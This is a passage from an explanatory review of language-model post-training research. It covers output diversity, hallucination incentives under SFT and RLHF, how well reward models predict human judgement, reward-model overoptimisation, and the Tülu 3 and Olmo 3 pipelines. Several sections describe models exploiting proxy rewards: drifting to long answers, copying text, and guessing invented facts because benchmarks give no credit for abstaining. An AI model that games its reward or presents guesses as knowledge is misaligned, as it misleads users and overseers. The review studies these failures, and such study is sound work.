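
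### Different words for the same content

The Olmo study also measured variety of wording and variety of meaning separately. Variety of meaning fell from 0.32 in the pretrained model to 0.12 in the Think version and 0.11 in the Instruct version, while variety of wording stayed about the same or rose. For stories written by the Think version, the wording score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 and the meaning score fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the trained models use varied vocabulary to say much the same thing.

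Some of the rise in the variety of wording may be an artefact of the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is. The team sampled every model at 0.6, below the 1.0 recommended for the pretrained model, which may have made that model repeat itself. Even so, this result complicates the claim that post-training forces a model into a single phrasing. For the story about a bear and a seal, a trained model might produce 16 versions with different sentences but essentially the same plot, which would be of little use to someone who wanted new ideas.

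Lower variety is not always a loss, since a model that gives the right answer every time varies less than one that makes many different mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues therefore also compared only the correct answers. On IFEval, 83% of the drop in variety remained, so the model's correct answers had themselves become less varied. On MBPP, a set of programming problems, only 38% remained, and the rest of the drop came from eliminating wrong programs. In story writing, the judge preferred the Think and Instruct versions to the pretrained model more than 97% of the time, despite their 63% loss of variety. Most users who ask for one story would probably accept less variety for a better story.

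### Similar answers from different models

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) extends the question to finished models from different developers. It introduces Infinity-Chat, a large collection of real open-ended requests, and reports that a single model repeats itself when asked again and that different models give similar answers. In its best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time, the models' responses reportedly fell into just two clusters.

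Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined that example in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They labelled what each response compared time to and applied several statistical methods, all of which contradicted the description of two clusters. They also object to using the similarity between responses to unrelated prompts as the baseline. Even two original answers about time will resemble each other more than an answer about time resembles one about cooking. Much of the similarity came from answering the same prompt, though some remained, and they leave open whether the effect is real. In any case, comparing finished products cannot separate the effects of RLHF from those of SFT, because developers use both and may train on similar text.

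One proposed cause of the lost variety lies in the human judgements themselves. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as typicality bias, the tendency of annotators to prefer familiar text to unusual text of the same quality. The formula for the optimal RLHF policy shows what such a bias would do. Suppose that people's scores include a bonus of $\alpha$ times the log-probability of the answer under the reference policy, so that more predictable text scores higher. The optimal policy then becomes

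$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta}\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $r$ is the score without the bonus. If two equally good phrasings start at a ratio of 3 to 1, and both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are 0.1, the exponent is 2 and the ratio becomes 9 to 1. With $\beta = 0.02$, it becomes 729 to 1. A slight taste for the familiar would thus turn the model's usual phrasing into almost its only one, and a better reinforcement learning algorithm would not help, because the bias is in the data.

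Changes to the training objective can restore some variety. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reviews work that replaced the usual KL penalty with other measures of distance, which made answers more varied but meant they matched human preferences somewhat less well. Other researchers added measures of variety directly to the reward to get a model to produce a wide range of test cases.

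Verbalized Sampling, the method that accompanies the typicality explanation, needs no training. Instead of asking for a joke about coffee, the user asks for five jokes and the probability of each, and a program picks one at random according to those probabilities. Asking for probabilities may not be what makes the method useful. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with a plain request for many answers, scoring how much of the range of answers the model covered. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o scored 92.8% with the plain request and 87.2% when the request also asked for probabilities. An 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 92.4% and 93.8%, respectively.

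Schaeffer and colleagues also found that prompting reliably made answers more varied. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes made when the model is used cannot solve the problem alone, but the only such change they tested was stopping the model from writing out its reasoning, which lowered accuracy and did not restore variety. Asking for several different answers works differently, because the model can avoid repeating the answers it has already given. At least some of the alternatives are therefore still available after training, even if the model seldom gives them when asked for a single answer.

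## Experiments on invented facts

The argument Goldberg considers decisive is about facts. He takes it from a talk by John Schulman, an OpenAI researcher and co-author of the InstructGPT paper, and concludes from it that developers must use reinforcement learning, because supervised training "teaches the model to lie".

The argument covers questions that a model has to answer from memory, such as when somebody was born, but not stories or tasks based on a text that the user supplies. Suppose a labeller writes a demonstration that gives a person's birthday. If the model learned the date in pretraining, SFT teaches it to answer such questions with facts it has learned. If it didn't, SFT still makes the date more probable. The model may just memorise the date, which does no harm but doesn't help with other questions. Or it may learn, more generally, to answer questions about birthdays with a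 specific date, whether or not it has learned the right one. Labellers can't avoid writing demonstrations that contain facts the model hasn't learned, because they don't know which facts it has learned.

In reinforcement learning, the model gives its own answer. Dates it makes up are nearly always wrong and score badly, so training should favour answering from knowledge or saying "I don't know", without anyone having to find out in advance what the model knows.

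Goldberg says that this argument "provably holds", but the step from unfamiliar facts to a general habit of guessing is an empirical claim. Readers who commented on his essay questioned that claim, arguing that if fine-tuning changes all of a model's weights, the model learns the new fact as it would in pretraining, and there is no reason for it to learn to make things up.

### When an answer is worth the risk

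Goldberg suggests a high reward for a correct answer, a fairly low one for abstaining and a strongly negative one for an error. Say a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and an error costs $c$ points. A model that is right with probability $p$ gains from answering only if

$$p - c(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With $c = 1$, the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. With $c = 3$ the threshold is 75%, and with $c = 9$ it is 90%. With no penalty for errors ($c = 0$), the threshold is zero, and even a random guess at a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores better on average than admitting ignorance.

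Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose printing the threshold and the penalty in the question itself, so that a model can adjust to any level of caution. (They give the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but their own formula gives 3.)

A reward model trained on comparisons can encode the same rule, although nobody chooses $c$ directly. Suppose well-informed raters prefer a correct answer to "I don't know" 90% of the time, and prefer "I don't know" to an error 75% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the correct answer scores 2.2 above "I don't know" and the error scores 1.1 below it. This is equivalent to $c = 0.5$, so, ignoring the KL penalty, the policy should answer whenever it is more than a third sure.

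Reinforcement learning can't reward "I don't know" if the model never says it, so Goldberg suggests teaching the phrase by supervised fine-tuning first. He also warns that either method may make the model abstain too often.

The rule also requires a model to have some internal measure of how likely it is to be right. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reviews evidence that larger models do, at least on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Post-training can make this measure less accurate. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, whose stated probabilities closely matched its accuracy on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, but less closely after reinforcement learning.

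### InstructGPT's hallucination figures

One commenter pointed out that the results in the InstructGPT paper seem to contradict Goldberg. A chart in the paper shows the SFT models making up information less often than the RLHF models. OpenAI's post about InstructGPT gives rates of 41% for GPT-3, 8% for SFT and 17% for InstructGPT. The paper gives 21% for InstructGPT, which is still far above the SFT figure.

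Another commenter replied that the chart pools all the model sizes, and that in the appendix the SFT model does better only at 175 billion parameters. The chart's caption confirms the pooling, and the appendix plots the ratings by size. But even if the commenter read that plot correctly, the reply is weak, because the 73% win rate over SFT comes from the 175-billion-parameter model. A higher rate of invented facts would therefore matter more there than at the smaller sizes. The commenter also counted failures to follow instructions as hallucinations, which is broader than the term's usual meaning.

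A better reply is that Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rate hallucination only on closed-domain tasks, such as summarising a text, where the answer should contain nothing that isn't in the input. Goldberg's argument excludes these tasks, which he thinks supervised training handles very well, so the chart doesn't test his argument. The SFT model may also have invented less because it wrote less, since its demonstrations were mostly short.

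The paper's closest measure of how the models answer from memory is TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. For the 175-billion-parameter models, the table gives the percentage of answers that automatic judges rated true and the percentage they rated both true and informative. The cautious instruction is to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain.

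| Prompt | Rating | GPT-3 | SFT | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six sample questions and answers | True | 28.4 | 51.5 | 71.2 |
| | True and informative | 25.1 | 27.1 | 68.9 |
| Cautious instruction | True | 57.0 | 66.5 | 81.5 |
| | True and informative | 22.6 | 25.7 | 49.4 |
| Both | True | 43.8 | 85.2 | 61.0 |
| | True and informative | 24.2 | 20.6 | 31.5 |

InstructGPT gave more answers that were both true and informative than SFT did with every prompt, which favours RLHF, but at 1.3 billion parameters its lead on the sample questions was under 2 points. When the prompt combined the samples with the cautious instruction, the larger SFT model gave true answers most often, but about three quarters of those were uninformative. It had learned without reinforcement learning to hold back when told to, but not to hold back selectively.

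TruthfulQA is also an imperfect test of Goldberg's argument, because a labeller can recognise a popular myth about heart attacks and mark it down whether or not the model "knows" better. The same labeller would be less likely to notice a wrong date for an obscure person's birthday.

### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, 2024) directly tested the half of the argument about supervised training. They fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, on short questions built from Wikidata, an open database of facts.

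The researchers first had to find out what the model knew. They put each question to the pretrained model with ten different sets of worked examples, and each time collected its most probable answer and 16 random samples. If none of these 170 answers was correct, they classed the fact as unknown. For example, when asked "Where is Benedict located?", the model gave guesses that included Louisiana and Texas, but never the correct answer, Hubbard County. About 36% of the facts in the dataset were unknown by this test.

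The team then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested the fine-tuned models on other questions. The models always gave an answer, so lower accuracy meant more invented facts.

The models learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When the team stopped training at the best point, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the models had learned few of the unknown facts, and removing those facts from the training set made almost no difference. After 50 passes the models had learned all the facts, and the unknown ones had become harmful. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of models trained on a single kind of fact.

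| Training facts | Stopped early: all questions | Stopped early: well-known facts | 50 passes: all questions | 50 passes: well-known facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable answer always correct | 40.5 | 98.7 | 40.0 | 98.4 |
| Most probable answer sometimes correct | 43.6 | 98.4 | 43.2 | 97.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 95.6 | 25.8 | 55.8 |

"Well-known facts" are test questions for which the pretrained model's most probable answer was always right. After 50 training passes over unknown facts, the model got nearly half of these questions wrong. Long training alone did not cause this, because the models trained on known facts hardly changed. The model absorbed the new facts but then made more mistakes about things it had known before, contrary to the commenters who thought that a model would simply absorb new facts.

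Across all the mixtures, the effect was close to linear. Accuracy fell by about 0.8 points for each additional 10% of the training set that consisted of unknown facts the model had learned, and rose by about 0.7 points for each additional 10% that consisted of known facts it had learned. The effect also appeared, at a bit under half the size, on types of question absent from the training data. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at saying who founded a company.

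Gekhman and colleagues take this as a sign that the model learns to answer without knowledge. The errors may instead come from a fault in how the model stores facts. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier work in which a newly learned answer became more probable even in unrelated contexts, so a model that has just learned "Hubbard County" may produce it where it doesn't belong. Scoring the model's answers should discourage both kinds of error, but the storage explanation gives less support to the idea that SFT teaches a model to lie.

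### A supervised way to teach "I don't know"

Goldberg thinks abstaining is hard to teach by supervised fine-tuning because nobody knows which facts the model has already learned. Gekhman and colleagues had measured this, so they could try teaching a model to abstain. They took a training set in which half the facts were new to the model, replaced the answers to those facts with "I don't know", and fine-tuned the model as usual.

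Trained on the original answers, the model answered every test question. It got 43.0% right when training stopped early and 38.8% after 50 passes. Trained on the new labels, it answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right. After 50 passes it answered slightly fewer, with the same accuracy.

Whether this is an improvement depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalised. Per 100 questions, the ordinary model gave 43 right answers and 57 wrong ones, and the abstaining model gave about 36 right and 22 wrong. If a right answer scores one point and a wrong answer scores zero, the ordinary model scores higher, 43 to 36. If a wrong answer loses one point, the abstaining model scores higher, 14 to −14. The two models tie at a penalty of only about 0.2 points per wrong answer, and the abstaining model scores higher at any larger penalty.

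A developer can therefore teach a model to abstain without reinforcement learning, which contradicts Goldberg's claim that it is required. As in reinforcement learning, though, the training signal depends on the model's own attempts, which determine the labels. Sorting the dataset also took a lot of computation, with more than 15 million model runs. The experiments don't show which approach works better, because the team trained no reinforcement learning model on the same facts. They used one model and short answers, and the team notes that filtering out unknown facts still needs testing on longer text.

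*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reports that standard post-training often makes a model state more false facts, and attributes this to both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on more factual answers did not necessarily produce a more factual model. As Gekhman and colleagues describe the experiment, a model fine-tuned on answers written with the help of retrieved documents was less accurate than one fine-tuned on answers that a pretrained model had written unaided, probably because the retrieved documents introduced facts that the model didn't know. The answers with retrieved facts were better by the usual standard, so the result counts against the view that better demonstrations solve everything.

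### Tests that reward guessing

Replacing SFT with reinforcement learning doesn't help if the reward also favours guessing, which Kalai and colleagues argue is normal. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, including GPQA, BBH and IFEval, nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a language model as the judge, and its marking scheme may still rank an honest "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains an invented fact. A developer who trains a model to do well on such tests is using $c = 0$.

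"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives an example in which the open model DeepSeek-V3 was asked three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's co-authors. The model was told to answer only if it knew, but it gave three different dates, all of them wrong.

Some errors begin in pretraining. Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model whose probabilities are well calibrated must get some arbitrary facts wrong. Its error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear only once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should invent at least about 20% of them. The theorem does not make invention inevitable after post-training. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites a separate proof, by Xu and colleagues (2024), that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. Kalai and colleagues reply that a model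 could avoid inventing anything by answering only from a fixed database and a calculator and otherwise saying "I don't know", though few people would want to use such a model.

Their account of post-training is a theoretical argument supported by a survey of benchmarks. They did not train models with different penalties to see how much less the models would invent. The arithmetic of the incentive is hard to dispute, but it is less certain how strongly public benchmarks shape a developer's actual rewards.

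### Raters who don't know the answer

The scoring rule assumes that somebody can tell a correct answer from an error, and in RLHF that is the rater. Suppose the developer wants errors to cost 3 points, but the rater notices only a share $d$ of them and gives the rest full marks. Answering now pays when

$$p > 1 - \frac{1}{d(1+c)}$$

If the rater catches every error, the threshold is the intended 75%. If the rater catches half of the errors, the threshold falls to 50%, and if the rater catches a quarter, it falls to zero. The model then does best by always guessing, even though the stated penalty for errors is heavy.

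Real raters may reward errors as well as miss them. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a plausible invention gets a higher reward than an admission of ignorance. Ouyang and colleagues generally told their labellers to skip judgements for which they lacked the expertise. This keeps out some bad labels but leaves the reward model with little data on the questions where invented facts are hardest to spot.

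Developers can tell raters to reward humility, as OpenAI did, but raters who can't check the facts will reward a humble tone instead. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT gave no prediction and cited too many unpredictable factors. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, its answer was that there was no clear answer, followed by what "some experts believe". The hedging in both responses had little to do with how certain the answer is. Ouyang and colleagues picked these examples to show mistakes, so they don't show how common the problem is.

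The reward model also can't make up for what raters don't know. Judging a summary or story may be easier than writing one, but a network that never learned a person's birthday can't recognise the date any better than it can produce it, because no pattern connects names to birthdays.

For questions like this, the reward must be based on a source of truth, such as a document the rater can consult or, as Goldberg proposes, a human-written reference answer. RLHF therefore still needs the stored answer it was supposed to make unnecessary, although the model no longer has to copy it. A developer who has a file of correct answers can also use it to produce the "I don't know" labels for supervised training.

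## Measurements of how well reward models predict human judgement

In RLHF, a reward model stands in for the people whose choices it was trained on, so the obvious test is how often it gives the higher score to the answer a person chose. Ouyang and colleagues split InstructGPT's labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted the choices of labellers in their training groups 72.4 ± 0.4% of the time and the choices of labellers in the held-out group 69.6 ± 0.9% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The small drop suggests that the models had mostly learned preferences the labellers shared, though all five groups worked on the same project under the same instructions.

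### How accurate a perfect reward model could be

The labellers agreed with each other 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time. A second team, hired only to evaluate the results, agreed 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time, and the researchers in the earlier summarisation project agreed 73 ± 4% of the time. The reward model's accuracy of 72.4% was close to the labellers' rate of agreement, but this doesn't show that it was as accurate as possible. A model that always predicts the majority's choice can agree with each of two people more often than they agree with each other, because each person sometimes makes an unusual choice.

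Suppose a share $p$ of labellers prefers the first of two answers. Two labellers chosen at random agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, while the best possible predictor matches a labeller with probability $p$ or $1-p$, whichever is larger. If labellers split 83.6% to 16.4% on every pair of answers, they would agree 72.6% of the time and a perfect predictor would be right 83.6% of the time. If they were unanimous on about 45% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, they would still agree about 73% of the time, but a perfect predictor would be right only 73% of the time. The highest achievable accuracy is therefore between 73% and 84%. InstructGPT's reward model was between 0 and 11 points below it, and the agreement rate alone isn't enough to narrow that range.

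Human judges are most likely to split evenly when two answers are close in quality. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward model that gave every answer its exact score would correctly predict 95% of human choices between answers whose scores are 3 apart, but would miss nearly half when the scores are only 0.1 apart. Accuracy also counts all misses equally, although choosing the wrong one of two nearly equal answers does little harm.

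### Labellers who rewarded copying

A reward model can also predict its labellers well and still reward the wrong behaviour, if the labellers' judgements differ from what the researchers intended. In Ziegler and colleagues' project, people picked the best of four texts, so guessing would give 25% agreement. The researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, but they agreed with the hired labellers only 38% of the time on positive continuations and 46% on summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers may have often disagreed among themselves because the texts were similar, but their lower agreement with the labellers suggests that the labellers were less careful or judged by a different standard.

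The summarisation models trained on these judgements mostly copied whole sentences, yet labellers preferred their summaries to the human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles. Labellers preferred the first three sentences of the source to the human summaries even more often, 97% and 89% of the time, which the researchers had not intended.

Ziegler and colleagues told the labellers to penalise inaccuracy and repetition but did not mention copying. Copied sentences are easy to spot and usually true, so a labeller who mainly checked for copying could work quickly. The team collected labels while the policy was training, which made quality control harder, and it did not notice the labellers' reliance on this shortcut in time.

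The labellers' preference for copied summaries may have been partly justified, because those summaries were more accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset, the copying models had made only supported statements in 26 and 29, compared with 8 and 19 for the supervised models. Stiennon and colleagues later found serious faults in the human-written news summaries, which may also explain some of the preference for copying. Ziegler and colleagues nevertheless saw a mismatch between the quality they wanted and the quality the labellers measured. A test of reward-model accuracy would not have revealed this mismatch, because it would have used the labellers' choices as the correct answers.

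### Length, word overlap and reward models on the same votes

Before training models with BLEU and with a reward model, Chang and colleagues checked how often each scorer agreed with people. They used 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between answers from two anonymous models, and left out ties. Other language models wrote the reference answers for BLEU. The models trained with BLEU did nearly as well as those trained with the reward model.

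| Scorer | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| Always prefer the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference from Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9% |
| BLEU, one reference from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, one reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
| BLEU, five references | 74.2% |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model, 27 billion parameters | 75.6% or 77.6% |

Chang and colleagues give the lower figure for the 27-billion-parameter model in their introduction and the higher one in their results. The discrepancy matters little because, with 889 votes, each percentage has a margin of error of about 3 points. The sample is also too small to rank the last three scorers with confidence.

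The length rule ignores what the answers say, yet it beats guessing by 15 points, more than half the 8-billion-parameter reward model's 27-point advantage over guessing. Longer answers may often be better, or people may simply prefer them for their length. These votes are not enough to tell which explanation is right, and a reward model trained on similar votes would learn to favour length either way.

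BLEU, a crude count of the words an answer shares with a few good reference answers, predicts people's choices almost as well as a reward model trained on a large set of comparisons. Good written answers must therefore contain much of the information about preferences that comparisons do. The average of the two scores matched users' choices more often than either score alone, so each contains some information that the other lacks.

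But the reference has to be good. A reference from the weakest model made BLEU less accurate than the length rule. Gemini's references were on average 4.5 times as long as the answers being judged, and their many unmatched words probably outweighed the useful ones. BLEU also needs a reference for every prompt, which a reward model does not. Since the best references came from commercial assistants, whose training used human preferences, the result doesn't show how well references written by ordinary labellers would do.

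In a larger sample of 18,219 votes, BLEU came closest to the reward models on writing and code and did poorly on mathematics. From the phrasing argument, one would expect the reverse, because a story has many good versions while a sum has one right answer. Chang and colleagues think BLEU does poorly on mathematics because equivalent expressions can look quite different.

### Overoptimisation

The agreement rates above are for answers that existed before any policy was trained against the reward model. Training then pushes the policy towards answers with high scores, including those the reward model scores highly by mistake. At first this mostly produces better answers, but past some point the answers get worse. This overoptimisation is an example of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

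In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how answer quality declines when a policy is optimised too far against a reward model. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of these, optimised a policy against each proxy, and scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

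Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. Gao and colleagues found that the average gold score follows

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where the starting policy scores 0, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy and the method. A larger $\beta$ means an earlier and steeper decline. For choosing the best of $n$ answers, the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. Suppose, for illustration, that $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.15$. The curve then peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta = 2$, where the gold score is $2 \times (0.6 - 0.3) = 0.6$. The KL divergence at this point is 4, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 148 answers.

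| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.38 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0.54 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 0.57 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 0.40 |

With these values, the answer the proxy scores highest among 60,000 is barely better than the one it scores highest among four. The formula itself is well supported, because Gao and colleagues chose it using data for up to 1,000 answers and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

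One example is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among the first 10 answers, the proxy model scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and the gold model gave it 0.48. Among the first 100, the proxy scored a description of a tornado highest, at 0.90, but the gold model gave it −0.34. Among 30,000, the proxy scored an answer about potholes highest, and the gold model gave it 0.55, more than it gave the sponge. So the gold model makes mistakes too, and scores for a single question are much more erratic than the averages.

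Random error in the proxy cannot explain the decline. If the proxy's score is the true score plus independent noise of equal variance, and both are normally distributed, an answer that scores 2 points above average on the proxy has an expected true score 1 point above average. The proxy exaggerates the gain, but a higher proxy score still means a better answer on average. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were better in every training comparison, the proxy may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where extra length helps. They had seen this in other InstructGPT experiments, where optimised policies produced very long answers although people would have preferred short ones.

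Larger proxies and more comparisons each delayed or reduced the decline, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. In these experiments, the KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early and did not produce better answers at a given distance from the starting policy, so it helped less than its usual justification suggests. Gao and colleagues caution that this result could depend on their training settings.

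Collecting new comparisons on the policy's latest answers is a more direct remedy, since it keeps the reward model's training data close to what the policy writes. Ziegler and colleagues tested this with 60,000 labels. Summarisation policies trained with labels collected throughout training beat those trained only with labels on the starting model's summaries, by 64% to 36% on Reddit posts and 65% to 35% on news.

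Overoptimisation also occurs in methods that train directly on stored preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

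In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the gold model's labels were right by definition, so the curves show only the damage from learning those labels imperfectly. They do not cover the failure that Ziegler and colleagues encountered.

### What more comparisons can buy

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the size of the dataset affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They treat the quality of each possible answer as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, they prove that the average improvement over the starting policy cannot exceed

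$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the chance that a given answer is relevant to the prompt. The logarithm makes extra comparisons pay off very slowly. Ignoring the constants, a developer has to square their number, say from 600 to 360,000, to raise the limit by 41%. The amount of KL divergence worth using only doubles.

The proof assumes that a comparison reveals nothing about answers outside it. This is a strange assumption for a reward model, which is meant to score new answers, so the bound may not hold in practice. The team still found the general pattern in its experiments. It used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to supply preferences, and trained Qwen3 proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of them. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the best achievable gain, one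 based on $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and one based on $\sqrt{M}$ explained 80.3%. The evidence for slow growth is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

Aouad and colleagues also added random errors that changed 33.6% of the labels, and the gains still grew at roughly the same slow rate. This is encouraging for human data, in which labellers disagree about a quarter of the time. But random errors don't represent the errors that labellers share, such as rewarding copying. The experiments also only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model, so the rule remains untested on human preferences and on policies trained by reinforcement learning.

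### Harder tests for current reward models

Benchmarks for reward models now often use answers that are objectively right or wrong, which removes the uncertainty about the highest achievable score. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on 1,865 prompts, most of them with one good answer and three bad ones. Leading models scored at least 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench, which used pairs of answers. The format probably accounts for some of the drop, because a model that prefers the good answer to each bad one 90% of the time would beat all three only 73% of the time if its errors were independent.

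Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, had the highest average score of the more than 100 models tested, at 84.1%. It scored 96.7% on safety but only 66.3% on following precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u. Several other high-ranking reward models scored below 45% on those instructions, where guessing would give 25%.

The Ties part of the benchmark comes close to testing the phrasing argument. For a request to name a colour of the rainbow, a reward model should score all seven colours above any wrong answer, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the right ones. The leading models scored between about 67 and 91 out of 100. Many of them therefore arbitrarily score some equally good answers higher than others, and training with a small KL penalty would exaggerate this bias. Ties uses questions with several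 short answers, though, so it is weaker evidence about paraphrases of a long explanation.

Reward models do worse when all the answers come from one language model, as they do in RLHF. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, sampled 32 answers per question from the same model and paired right answers with wrong ones. The best reward model chose the right answer 69% of the time on average, and 59% on GPQA's science questions. A baseline that judged by length scored 46%, slightly worse than guessing, although length did predict which answers Chatbot Arena users liked.

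Frick and colleagues also had each reward model choose from a growing number of answers, up to 32. On the MBPP-Plus programming problems, many reward models chose worse programs as the number of answers grew. Tests that ran the code determined which programs worked, so overoptimisation can occur without an artificial gold model like the one Gao and colleagues used. It can also begin long before 60,000 samples.

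### Accuracy and the quality of the trained policy

A more accurate reward model doesn't necessarily produce a better policy, because it also matters which pairs of answers the model ranks wrongly. Suppose people rank the three moon-landing answers with the pictures first, the rocket second and the list of further requests last. One reward model ranks the rocket first, the pictures second and the list last. Another ranks the pictures first, the list second and the rocket last. Each gets two of the three pairs right. The second model's mistake looks worse, but heavy optimisation against that model leads to the pictures, the best answer, while optimisation against the first leads to the rocket.

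When reward models differ only in size and amount of data, accuracy may still be a fair guide to their performance in use. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on unseen comparisons were equally robust to optimisation. Malik and colleagues found that RewardBench 2 scores correlated strongly with results when reward models were used to choose the best of several answers from a fixed model.

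The benchmark was a less reliable guide to training with PPO. Performance could drop significantly when the reward model and the policy came from different families of pretrained models, so Malik and colleagues advise against choosing a reward model by its benchmark score alone. This fits the account of overoptimisation, because PPO moves the policy towards answers that may not be in a benchmark's fixed set.

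Chang and colleagues similarly tested whether references that make BLEU agree with users more often also train better policies. Across references from five sources, the correlation between BLEU's agreement with users and policy performance was 0.34, which they call moderately strong. With so few sources, the correlation is too uncertain to show much.

In the most direct test, Frick and colleagues trained the same language model against different reward models and had people judge the results on Chatbot Arena. Among the top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse policies after training. Those scores may have been too close together to mean much, so this doesn't show that accuracy is harmful. But a developer choosing between good reward models may have to train a policy with each one and ask people to compare the answers. Frick and colleagues designed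 their own benchmark to avoid this expense.

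## What published training pipelines use

The most detailed training recipes of recent years follow the same order as InstructGPT, starting with written answers, then using comparisons between answers, and ending with reinforcement learning. But other language models now write most of the answers and make most of the comparisons, and the rewards in the last stage come mainly from programs that check the model's answers.

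### Two pipelines with public data

The Allen Institute for AI publishes its training data and code along with its models. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes how the institute trained Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 models to follow instructions. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) covers a model that the institute also pretrained, and whose output variety Karouzos and colleagues measured. Its Think version writes out its reasoning before answering, and its Instruct version answers directly. Both Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 went through SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning with mostly verifiable rewards.

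| Model | Written answers for SFT | Pairs for DPO | Prompts for reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, 8 billion parameters | 939,344 | 271,409 | 29,946 |
| Tülu 3, 70 billion parameters | 939,344 | 334,302 | 29,946 |
| Olmo 3 Think, 7 billion | 2,268,468 | 200,000 | 104,869 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, 7 billion | 2,152,112 | 259,922 | 171,950 |

InstructGPT's labellers wrote demonstrations for some prompts and ranked answers for 2.6 times as many. The newer pipelines have about 3 to 11 written answers for every preference pair, probably because written answers cost less once people no longer had to write them. For Tülu 3, GPT-4o wrote the solutions to about 220,000 invented mathematics problems, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 35,000 Python programs. The two collections that Lambert and colleagues credit to expert annotators or volunteers make up under 2% of its SFT prompts.

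Two other reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote most of the answers used to train Olmo 3 Think. Ettinger and colleagues kept only programs that passed tests and only answers that followed any checkable instructions, so they were already using verification to help choose the labelled answers.

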